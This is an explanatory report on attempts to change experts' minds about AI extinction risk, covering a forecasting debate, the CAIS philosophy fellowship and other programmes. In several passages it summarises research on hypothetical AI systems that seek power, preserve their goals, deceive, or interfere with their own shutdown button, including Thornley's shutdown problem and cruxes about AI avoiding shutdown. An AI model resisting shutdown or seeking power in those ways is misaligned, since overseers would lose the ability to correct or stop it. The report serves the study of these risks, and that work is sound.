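The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and argued well for their view. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more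 widely.

The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the most the organisers would pay for over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics worked longer partly because they had to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other texts that its staff had recommended. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The sceptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

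Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might reduce their disagreement.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
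|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. The two groups' median odds changed by similar proportions, about a quarter for the concerned group and a fifth for the sceptics, although the concerned group's five-point fall was much larger in absolute terms.

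Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but it isn't clear that the sceptics persuaded them. Three credited outside events, as governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, though one of these three said the change came mainly from thinking harder about regulation, which the project may have prompted. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover was somewhat more likely to stop short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

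### What would change their minds?

The participants mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. They and the organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed a few of these into four questions that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely an event was to happen, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did.

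Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal her current 20%. A good crux for Alice is therefore an event that has a fair chance of happening and would change her estimate a lot.

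One of the best cruxes in the project was very similar. It was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a group like it, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between them. For the median pair, the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

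The average is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance, though it would raise their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance, but its median estimate of catastrophe would be 25% with the finding and about 23% without it.

Any question would have run into the same difficulty, because a very low estimate leaves little room for expected change. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can, to be consistent, see at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to change very little may therefore still be willing to change if something surprising happens. The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. A funder who wants to persuade them has a reason to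 pay for careful tests of AI systems before paying for another month of debate.

Some of the questions people argue about most were useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after learning whether AI had raised American economic growth by 2030, or whether the government had required companies to test AI models before deployment.

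The opinions of respected peers mattered much more. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would be 1% if they did and 0.02% if they didn't. The views of leading alignment researchers mattered similarly to the concerned group, whose median estimate would be 6% if those researchers changed their minds and about 32% if they didn't.

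This gives some support to Logan Riggs's hope that researchers who change their minds will influence their colleagues. But Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. It would be a weaker sign of new information if it came after a funder had paid the researcher for three months.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

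The project tested four explanations for why the disagreement had lasted. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides had never understood each other. A funder would probably have liked that explanation most, because more time might then bring the sides together. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out and that killing everybody would be hard. The sceptics could describe instrumental convergence and the pressures that might make AI developers careless.

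Listing someone's arguments is a fairly easy test of understanding after eight weeks of reading their posts. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

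Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there was no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the project. There is also no evidence that they wouldn't have, and half of the concerned group spent 31 hours or less.

Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. Karger was saddest about not finding strong evidence for this one, because if it were true, time would have settled much of the dispute. The cruxes show that no single event before 2030 would settle much. But the organisers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so a combination of events could matter much more.

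Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

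The disagreement also shrank when the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics didn't find their own forecasts for this century reassuring. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Karger that people who expect the danger later might still want many of the same precautions, though less urgently.

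The two sides disagree about more than dates. The thousand-year question counted a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being as well as extinction, so people could agree on the total while fearing different things. They also disagreed about whether AI would kill most people, not just about whether a few would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

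The last explanation was that the two sides had different views of how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, a precedent for what can happen to a less intelligent species. They also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. This explanation is plausible, but it's the hardest of the four to test, because almost any disagreement that remains after eight weeks of discussion could be called a difference in worldview.

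### An argument in steps

Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI shows how people can understand an argument with many steps and still reach very different conclusions. Open Philanthropy commissioned experts to review the report, and superforecasters later examined its argument too. Carlsmith divided the case for AI risk into premises and gave each one a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Hadshar reports his figures for the first four, which concern the period up to 2070:

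- a 65% chance that people will be able to build, at a bearable cost, advanced AI systems that make plans and understand the strategic situation they are in
- an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build and use them
- a 40% chance that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to use
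- a 65% chance that some of them will then seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion worth.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so he must have thought that damage on this scale would lead to one a little more than a third of the time.

Suppose a reviewer accepts the structure of the argument but thinks each of the four probabilities should be half as large. None of those disagreements is extreme, but together they divide the 14% by 16, leaving less than 1%. If the reviewer and someone who accepts the 14% debated only the final number, they would seem much further apart than they are on any single premise. If they compare premises, they can see which one to discuss first, and a funder can tell whether the reviewer needs to talk to someone about alignment or about the pace of AI progress.

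Splitting an argument up like this can make the conclusion seem too unlikely if catastrophe could also happen in ways that the premises leave out. Several concerned participants in the 2023 project made a related point when they replied to the sceptics that, although many things may have to go wrong for humanity to die out, many also have to go right for it to survive.

### Would other people have moved?

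The simplest reading of the two projects is that argument doesn't change the minds of people who already know the subject. The sceptics of 2023 had 80 hours and barely changed their estimates, whereas newcomers at Harvard raised theirs by 12 points after about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much explicit argument determines beliefs about AI risk, compared with worldviews that are hard to put into words or motives that have little to do with evidence.

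But the sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% through a tournament meant to persuade them, and the organisers had chosen the concerned participants partly for their ability to argue their side. Both groups were probably less likely than most people to change their minds. Nobody was picked for being undecided, and we can't learn much about anyone else from 22 participants.

The sceptics' professions also make the result harder to interpret. Nine of them were superforecasters, so the dispute was partly between generalists and specialists. One sceptic, asked about the future price of computing power, admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". A machine learning researcher who rejects the arguments for AI risk would have different objections, probably more technical ones, and might respond to technical answers. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, which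 was too few to test this.

Open Philanthropy's involvement is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is unlikely to explain the result. It paid for the work, suggested some of the concerned participants, recommended reading for the sceptics and provided one of the specialists they questioned. Any influence this had should have made people more concerned, yet the sceptics hardly moved and the concerned group became slightly less worried. The funder may still have affected how strong a case each side heard. Only the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with specialists, and the concerned participants might have moved further if they had spent as long on the best sceptical work.

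Participants interacted only online. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether people would do better if they met in person, did more background research and stayed in contact for longer. It also suggests working with fewer people who get on especially well, with researchers to help them. That might well produce more agreement, although people who get on well may also agree out of politeness.

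The project also had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks. The concerned group might have become less worried without talking to any sceptics, and the sceptics might have become more worried after GPT-4 if they hadn't spent those weeks defending their position. The two projects are good evidence that a few dozen hours of online debate won't bring committed opponents together, but poor evidence about people who are still undecided.

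A funder who wanted criticism rather than changed minds would have more reason to be pleased. The project used 22 people's time to produce a set of clear questions, show which popular questions don't matter, and record what each side expects to happen.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The tournament's two groups made fairly similar forecasts of short-run AI progress, and both expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), understanding of long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

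| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though not well. They had expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035. The four results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably lay behind all of them. Multiplying the probabilities together as if they were independent makes the actual outcome about 65 times more likely under the experts' view of AI progress than under the superforecasters' view, but the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

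The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all the questions with known answers. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts made larger errors on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

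The results give sceptics a reason to reconsider how fast AI is improving. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters in 2022 suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. On these four measures it clearly wasn't. But most of the tournament's participants already expected AGI by 2100, and the superforecasters still thought extinction unlikely if AGI came, so faster progress undermines only part of their case. The institute found no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts had been and how worried they were about the long run.

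Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. That is a good reason to ask people who disagree for their estimates, even if none of them changes their mind.

The next large batch of answers will come in 2030. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project, including the one about METR, will also have answers by then.

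## Fellowships lasting months

In spring 2023, about a dozen academic philosophers were partway through a full-time fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco. The fellowship gave each of them more than a thousand hours, while the sceptics in that spring's debate could claim pay for at most 80 hours each. The philosophers' job was to write papers rather than make forecasts, and several of the papers weaken well-known arguments for AI risk.

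### Seven months in San Francisco

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered each philosopher $60,000, a housing stipend and, for students, payment of university fees. The fellowship would run from January to August 2023. The $60,000 comes to about $8,600 a month, which is a lot for a doctoral student and fairly ordinary for a professor.

The terms suited people who already wanted to work on AI. Zhang told readers of the announcement that fellows would work full time and could do unrelated research only in their free time. One interested reader wasn't sure about taking seven months off a PhD. A philosopher who thought AI risk was overblown would have had even less reason to apply.

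CAIS wanted fellows to find an unclear idea in the AI safety literature, clarify it and publish the result. One sample question on its page *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* is whether advanced AI could pose an existential risk at all, so fellows were free to answer no. Nine of the 13 guest speakers were philosophers or ethicists, including Vincent Müller, who had co-written a paper arguing that the standard case for existential risk relies on two incompatible meanings of "intelligence". The other four were AI researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt, whose posts came top in Gates and Burns's reading study.

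Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts on the AI Alignment Forum as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* and asked for feedback, so their criticisms reached the people most likely to have a good reply.

### A superintelligence with random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow examined Nick Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which lists five things a superintelligence would probably seek: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom took this as a reason to think that building a superintelligence would lead to existential catastrophe by default.

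Gallow tests the claim in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia and assuming we know nothing about her desires. He lists the possible outcomes of her actions, randomly assigns how much she wants each one, and asks which action she would rationally choose.

If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to choose either. For example, she might be able to seize a power station or leave it alone. For every set of desires that favours seizing it, there is an equally likely set, with high and low values reversed, that favours leaving it.

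Small biases appear when there are more options. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain outcome is more often the best or worst option. Suppose she can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin-flips, all five possible outcomes differ, and her desires follow a bell curve. She will then choose the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias. This doesn't obviously make her dangerous. Trying to eliminate humanity, for example, could leave a lot to chance, because people would respond unpredictably.

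Sia also leans towards choices that lead to more choices, but Gallow shows that this isn't the same as wanting to survive. In one example, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, because the safe option leads to no further decisions. If every complete plan is equally likely to suit her desires, she will probably choose roulette.

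Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her current desires in many decisions. He accepts that this may make her unlikely to let people switch her off in order to change those desires. So he does not reject this part of Bostrom's argument, which is a part that worries alignment researchers a good deal.

Much of Gallow's case depends on the point that power may be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing. Similarly, having a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Some people reply that getting power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

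The main limitation of Gallow's proofs is that nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. Someone who thinks that training AI systems on long, difficult tasks will teach them to gather resources can accept the proofs and still be worried. The proofs show that this person needs evidence about training and can't rely on the idea of a rational agent alone. Gallow calls for more empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they want anything.

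*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's point by arguing that some versions of the argument may depend heavily on how engineers build AI systems. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the original claim. He finds some truth in it but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents people fear most.

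In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, another fellow, Nathaniel Sharadin, asked what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and whether existing philosophical accounts support Bostrom's argument. Cheaper arrangements have produced similar criticism. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors met in a reading group, argues that rational agents needn't try to preserve their goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible.

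### Missing theorems and the off switch

Elliott Thornley criticised a different argument. For about 15 years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems", according to which an agent may end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had unless it acts as if it is maximising expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The writers reasoned that advanced AI would avoid such mistakes and so would maximise expected utility, and that agents that do this tend to seek power and resist shutdown.

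In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley goes through the theorems people usually cite and finds that none supports this claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention agents losing out. Some of the other theorems do, but they concern only an agent's beliefs or assume some of the axioms.

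Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent comparing any two things either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't choose, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences aren't complete.

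A trader might try to exploit the gap. You have the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers you the album for both. You may accept, because you prefer neither side of the trade. The trader then offers you the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If you accept, you have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley's answer is never to choose anything you like less than an option you have already turned down, so you would keep the album. He shows that an agent who knows what trades are coming and plans ahead can follow this rule without acting against its preferences.

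One reader objected that the title was wrong, because theorems about a kind of coherence do exist. Thornley replied that he had used earlier writers' definition of the term. The argument's scope matters more than this dispute. The argument shows that an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation, but not that the AI systems people build will have such preferences.

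CAIS dates this paper to 20 February 2023, no more than about seven weeks after the fellowship began. Thornley described it as part of the fellowship, but may well have arrived with the idea, given how quickly such a detailed critique was published, and CAIS may have paid only for the time to write it up.

Thornley's other main paper from the fellowship, *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), gives people more reason to worry. He asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when this leaves them worse off.

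*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) illustrates the basic difficulty with a simple case from Thornley. An agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or stop anyone from pressing it. It will prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to achieve more while running, press it if it expects to do better switched off, and leave the decision to people only if it sees no advantage either way. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its last decision.

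Thornley (2025) later used preferential gaps to propose a solution. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Imagine a trading program that prefers earning $100 to earning $50 before a shutdown on Monday, and likewise before a shutdown on Friday, but has no preference between any amount earned by Monday and any amount earned by Friday. It would have no reason to pay $10 to delay the shutdown, because it would be $10 poorer whichever day the shutdown came and wouldn't value the extra days.

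Thornley criticized one argument for expecting AI to resist shutdown, made another more precise, and then used an idea from the criticism to suggest a remedy. A simple tally of papers for and against the AI risk arguments would not show this.

### Language agents and other papers

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents are safer than the AI systems that had alarmed earlier writers. These agents use a language model to reason but keep their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary text. People can therefore read an agent's plans and tell it what to do in plain words, instead of hoping that rewards teach it the right goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also entered the argument in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest.

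Their argument works only if the text controls what the agent does. Training may have given the underlying language model other aims, and a written plan can leave things out, like the one-page memo from the imaginary chief executive in Gates's interviews. Even so, the paper raised a fair objection to arguments that assumed nobody could read an AI's goals.

Goldstein also wrote *Shutdown-Seeking AI* with Pamela Robinson of the Australian National University. They proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People could shut a system down in return for useful work, and a system that escaped control would switch itself off. But it might instead cause enough trouble to make people shut it down.

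Goldstein also co-wrote a survey of AI deception with CAIS staff and others, which adds to the case for concern. Some of the fellows' papers hardly touched on catastrophe. For example, Jacqueline Harding and three others argued that language models cannot replace human participants in research. Scoring that paper by whether it agrees with the AI risk arguments would not be useful.

### What did a paper cost?

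The Center for AI Safety reported 18 papers during 2023, and its *AISN #28* (2023) gave the total as 21 by the end of the year. Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand attempts to fool them) and prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Twelve fellows at $60,000 each would have received $720,000 in total.

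| Money counted | Cost per paper, if 18 | Cost per paper, if 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends for twelve fellows | $40,000 | about $34,000 |
| The whole grant | about $80,000 | about $68,000 |

The lower figures leave out housing, student fees, speakers, offices and the staff who ran the programme. The higher ones include the workshop and the prizes, which had little to do with the philosophers. Based on a count of 18 papers, Open Philanthropy therefore paid at most $80,000 for each, but the full cost could have been higher if CAIS also used other money. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, after the fellowship had begun, so CAIS must have committed to the fellowship before that date.

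Both calculations treat all papers as equal and assume that the fellows would have written none of them without the fellowship. Thornley's early post is a reason to doubt that assumption. Several people who weren't fellows also worked on the survey of deception. CAIS listed the survey separately among the highlights of its own research, so anyone adding up what CAIS achieved in 2023 could easily count it twice.

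Counting only papers also undervalues the fellowship. CAIS credits the fellows with three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books and several op-eds. Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The issue received more than 30 submissions. If the fellowship led even a few philosophers outside CAIS to write on the subject, that may have mattered more than another paper by a fellow.

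The fellowship looks cheap next to Logan Riggs's proposal. The whole grant was less than Riggs would have paid two researchers for three months, and it funded papers that people can read and dispute.

### Which papers and people lasted?

The fellowship's news page lists 13 papers and drafts up to October 2023, at least eight of which reached academic journals. Four had done so when CAIS compiled the list, including the argument about language agents, which appeared in *AI & Society*. Goldstein's survey of deception came out in *Patterns* in 2024. *Philosophical Studies* published Goldstein and Robinson's paper the same year, according to Australian Catholic University's *Simon David Goldstein*. The journal also accepted Thornley's paper on shutdown and published Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* in April 2024.

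Publication in *Philosophical Studies* is a respectable result, but philosophers with no connection to the fellowship might give it slightly less weight because a fellow and the director of CAIS edited the journal's special issue on the subject. Gallow's conclusions, at least, didn't change before publication. His 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, has the same abstract as the later version, although he changed the title from a question to something closer to a conclusion.

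Thornley's career changed most clearly. He wrote on his LessWrong profile, under the name EJT, that his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would now be mostly about AI. He has since moved to MIT, and the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* describes his main focus as the shutdown problem. In June 2026 he published an article with the philosopher William MacAskill on making AI systems risk-averse, and in July he posted about a way to train AI systems to generalise better.

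Goldstein moved further from his old subject, philosophical logic. Forethought's *Simon Goldstein* describes his current research as the study of economic and legal institutions for a future with AI. He is now at the University of Hong Kong, where Sharadin also works and has organised a workshop on testing AI systems.

Other fellows were already closer to the field. Kirk-Giannini became interested in AI and other new technologies as a graduate student, according to Rutgers University, which now lists the philosophy of AI first among his specialties. He and another former fellow, William D'Alessandro, reviewed work on AI safety for other philosophers in *Philosophy Compass* in 2025. Robert Long had already worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on existential risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Robert Long*. Nick Laskowski still works mainly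 on moral and social philosophy, though MINT Research's page *Nick Laskowski* mentions recent work on whether an AI could have a conscience.

The fellowship doesn't deserve all the credit for this. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before it began, and many philosophers without a fellowship became interested in AI over the next three years. Thornley and Goldstein are the most likely to have changed their work because of CAIS, but even they might have made the same move a little later without it.

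CAIS told applicants it would be excited to run the programme again if it went well. It later offered a three-month fellowship to academics in law, economics, international relations and related fields, according to the University of Georgia School of Law, one of whose professors won a place. Three months is easier for an established professor to arrange, and academics in those fields may have more to contribute on regulation than on the nature of rational agents.

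### Bringing in biologists and lawyers

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) also recruits from outside computer science but pairs most fellows with people who already work on alignment. Nora and Dusan ran the 2023 fellowship from June to September and describe it in *Retrospective*. It had 18 fellows, typically postdocs or students near the end of a PhD, and 11 mentors. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers thought this turned out well, and it helped with the shortage of people able to supervise.

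The fellows spent the first half of the programme working remotely and discussing AI risk in reading groups, and the second half together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided housing and an office. They wrote three reports on their goals and progress, including a "pre-mortem", in which a researcher imagines that the project has failed and asks why. About 170 people attended the final presentations. Running the programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, plus some outside help.

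Some fellows drew directly on their original fields. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed holding AI developers strictly liable for harm, with punitive damages to account for risks too large to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, looked for abilities that emerge when many language models work together. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier worked on a critique of MACHIAVELLI, a test of ethical behaviour in AI that CAIS had listed among its own achievements that year.

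Some projects fell short. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm with several properties that decision theorists want, but the result lacked some important ones. One fellow reported that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer neatly to artificial networks, and that some may not be useful there at all. Another fellow submitted no written work. Nora and Dusan deserve credit for listing all 18 projects, since an account of only the best five would have looked more impressive but been much less informative to a funder.

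Nora and Dusan's overall assessment is favourable. They thought the research was better than in 2022 and were surprised by how many fellows remained committed to AI risk. They also believed that the programme had led more fellows to enter the field who wouldn't have otherwise, but they don't give a number or explain how they judged this. The 2023 fellows had about three years more research experience on average, so they might have done better work even if the programme had stayed the same. Nora and Dusan credit some of the improvement to the reports and the time in Prague, which is plausible, but those effects are hard to separate from the effect of better recruitment.

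The praise from mentors is also hard to interpret. One mentor, a longtime alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that a fellow "will clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die". The remark may have been partly a joke, and the mentor was not a neutral judge.

Some fellows joined other AI safety organisations or became research affiliates of PIBBSS. PIBBSS began hosting several full-time affiliates in January 2024, while it was selecting that year's fellows. It also began to choose more concrete research directions based on its own views. Eleni Angelou, a philosopher of science and 2023 fellow, has since co-written a paper on a problem that researchers need to solve before they can build a deception detector, and has worked on policy for automating AI research safely.

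None of the 18 projects seems to have set out mainly to refute an AI risk argument, although Angelou did some side work on how mature the arguments are. This isn't surprising, since PIBBSS offered fellows a way into alignment research and gave most of them a mentor from the field. CAIS gave its philosophers a broader assignment, and they produced more criticism of the arguments.

### Scott Aaronson's leave

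OpenAI tried something similar with one person, Scott Aaronson, who had wanted a technical problem he couldn't resist before he would work on alignment. In 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to join the company. He planned to stay for a year and stayed for two.

His best-known project there was a way to mark text written by a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with a calculation based on a secret key and the preceding few words. The calculation gives each candidate word a number, r, between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program then chooses the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. Over many different passages, this selects each word as often as random picking would.

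Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can recalculate the numbers. In marked text, the chosen words have values of r unusually close to 1, and the evidence gets stronger with every sentence. But another program can remove most of the signal by paraphrasing the text. OpenAI built a working version but had not added it to ChatGPT by the time Aaronson left in 2024.

The watermark was clever and useful, but it addressed cheating, spam and propaganda more than loss of control. A researcher could do this work well while giving almost no weight to the AI risk arguments. During his leave, Aaronson described himself as a "Reform" rather than "Orthodox" believer in alignment, meaning roughly that he preferred problems where people could make testable progress. He later started a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. The group may be a better result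 than the watermark for a funder who wants research, because it can train students.

### Grants for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million, to interest many such experts at once. It offered up to £1 million per project to researchers in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. It also published lists of open problems in terms those researchers would recognise. This follows Gates's and Hobbhahn's advice to start with a concrete problem close to a researcher's current work.

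In February 2026 the institute announced a first round of about 60 grants, with £27 million by then available for the programme. By December the winners had held their grants for less than a year, which is too short to judge the research. The results may also be weak evidence about the effects of paid engagement, because applicants had to propose a project before receiving any money, and someone who writes a good alignment proposal has usually already accepted that the problem is worth working on.

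### Did anyone enrol sceptics?

None of the four programmes appears to have set out to recruit sceptics, and none has published a record of what participants believed before and after. Thornley refuted a claim that some arguments for AI risk relied on, but he is not a sceptic. He told the Future of Life Institute that reducing existential risk is extremely important.

Gallow may have been closer to one, but it isn't clear from his papers whether he arrived in San Francisco with his doubts or developed them there. The papers do suggest that fellows felt free to disagree with their hosts. At the end of May 2023, CAIS published a statement warning of extinction from AI. Two weeks later it listed Gallow's draft on its website, and Gallow thanked Hendrycks for his feedback.

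CAIS and PIBBSS could easily have asked their fellows for a probability of catastrophe on the first day and again on the last, since both organisations ran surveys. PIBBSS asked fellows to complete a final survey as well as their three reports. CAIS surveyed attendees of another of its events, a 2023 workshop on law and AI, and reported that all the researchers who replied came away with more research ideas and that 91% found it very useful for meeting collaborators.

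## Measuring whether minds changed

Even if CAIS and PIBBSS had collected those two probabilities from each fellow, they could not have told how much of any change was due to the fellowships, because opinions about AI also change with the news. Measuring a programme's effect requires planning before it begins, because some of the necessary information cannot be collected afterwards.

### Choosing the outcome

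The most precise measure is a probability, such as a participant's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but "existential catastrophe" needs a careful definition. In its 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute counted extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One reader of the results thought extinction from AI was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. If that reader were asked about extinction in January and extremely bad outcomes in June, their estimate would rise about fivefold even if their views hadn't changed.

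Small differences in wording also affect forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A random half gave the number of years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for particular years. The first version implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second within 34. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so organisers should use exactly the same wording every time.

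Asking people whether they agree with a statement is easier, but the statement may commit them to very little. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. If most people already agree with a statement, there is also little room for agreement to rise. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% did afterwards. A statement that about half of people accept at the start is better for measuring change.

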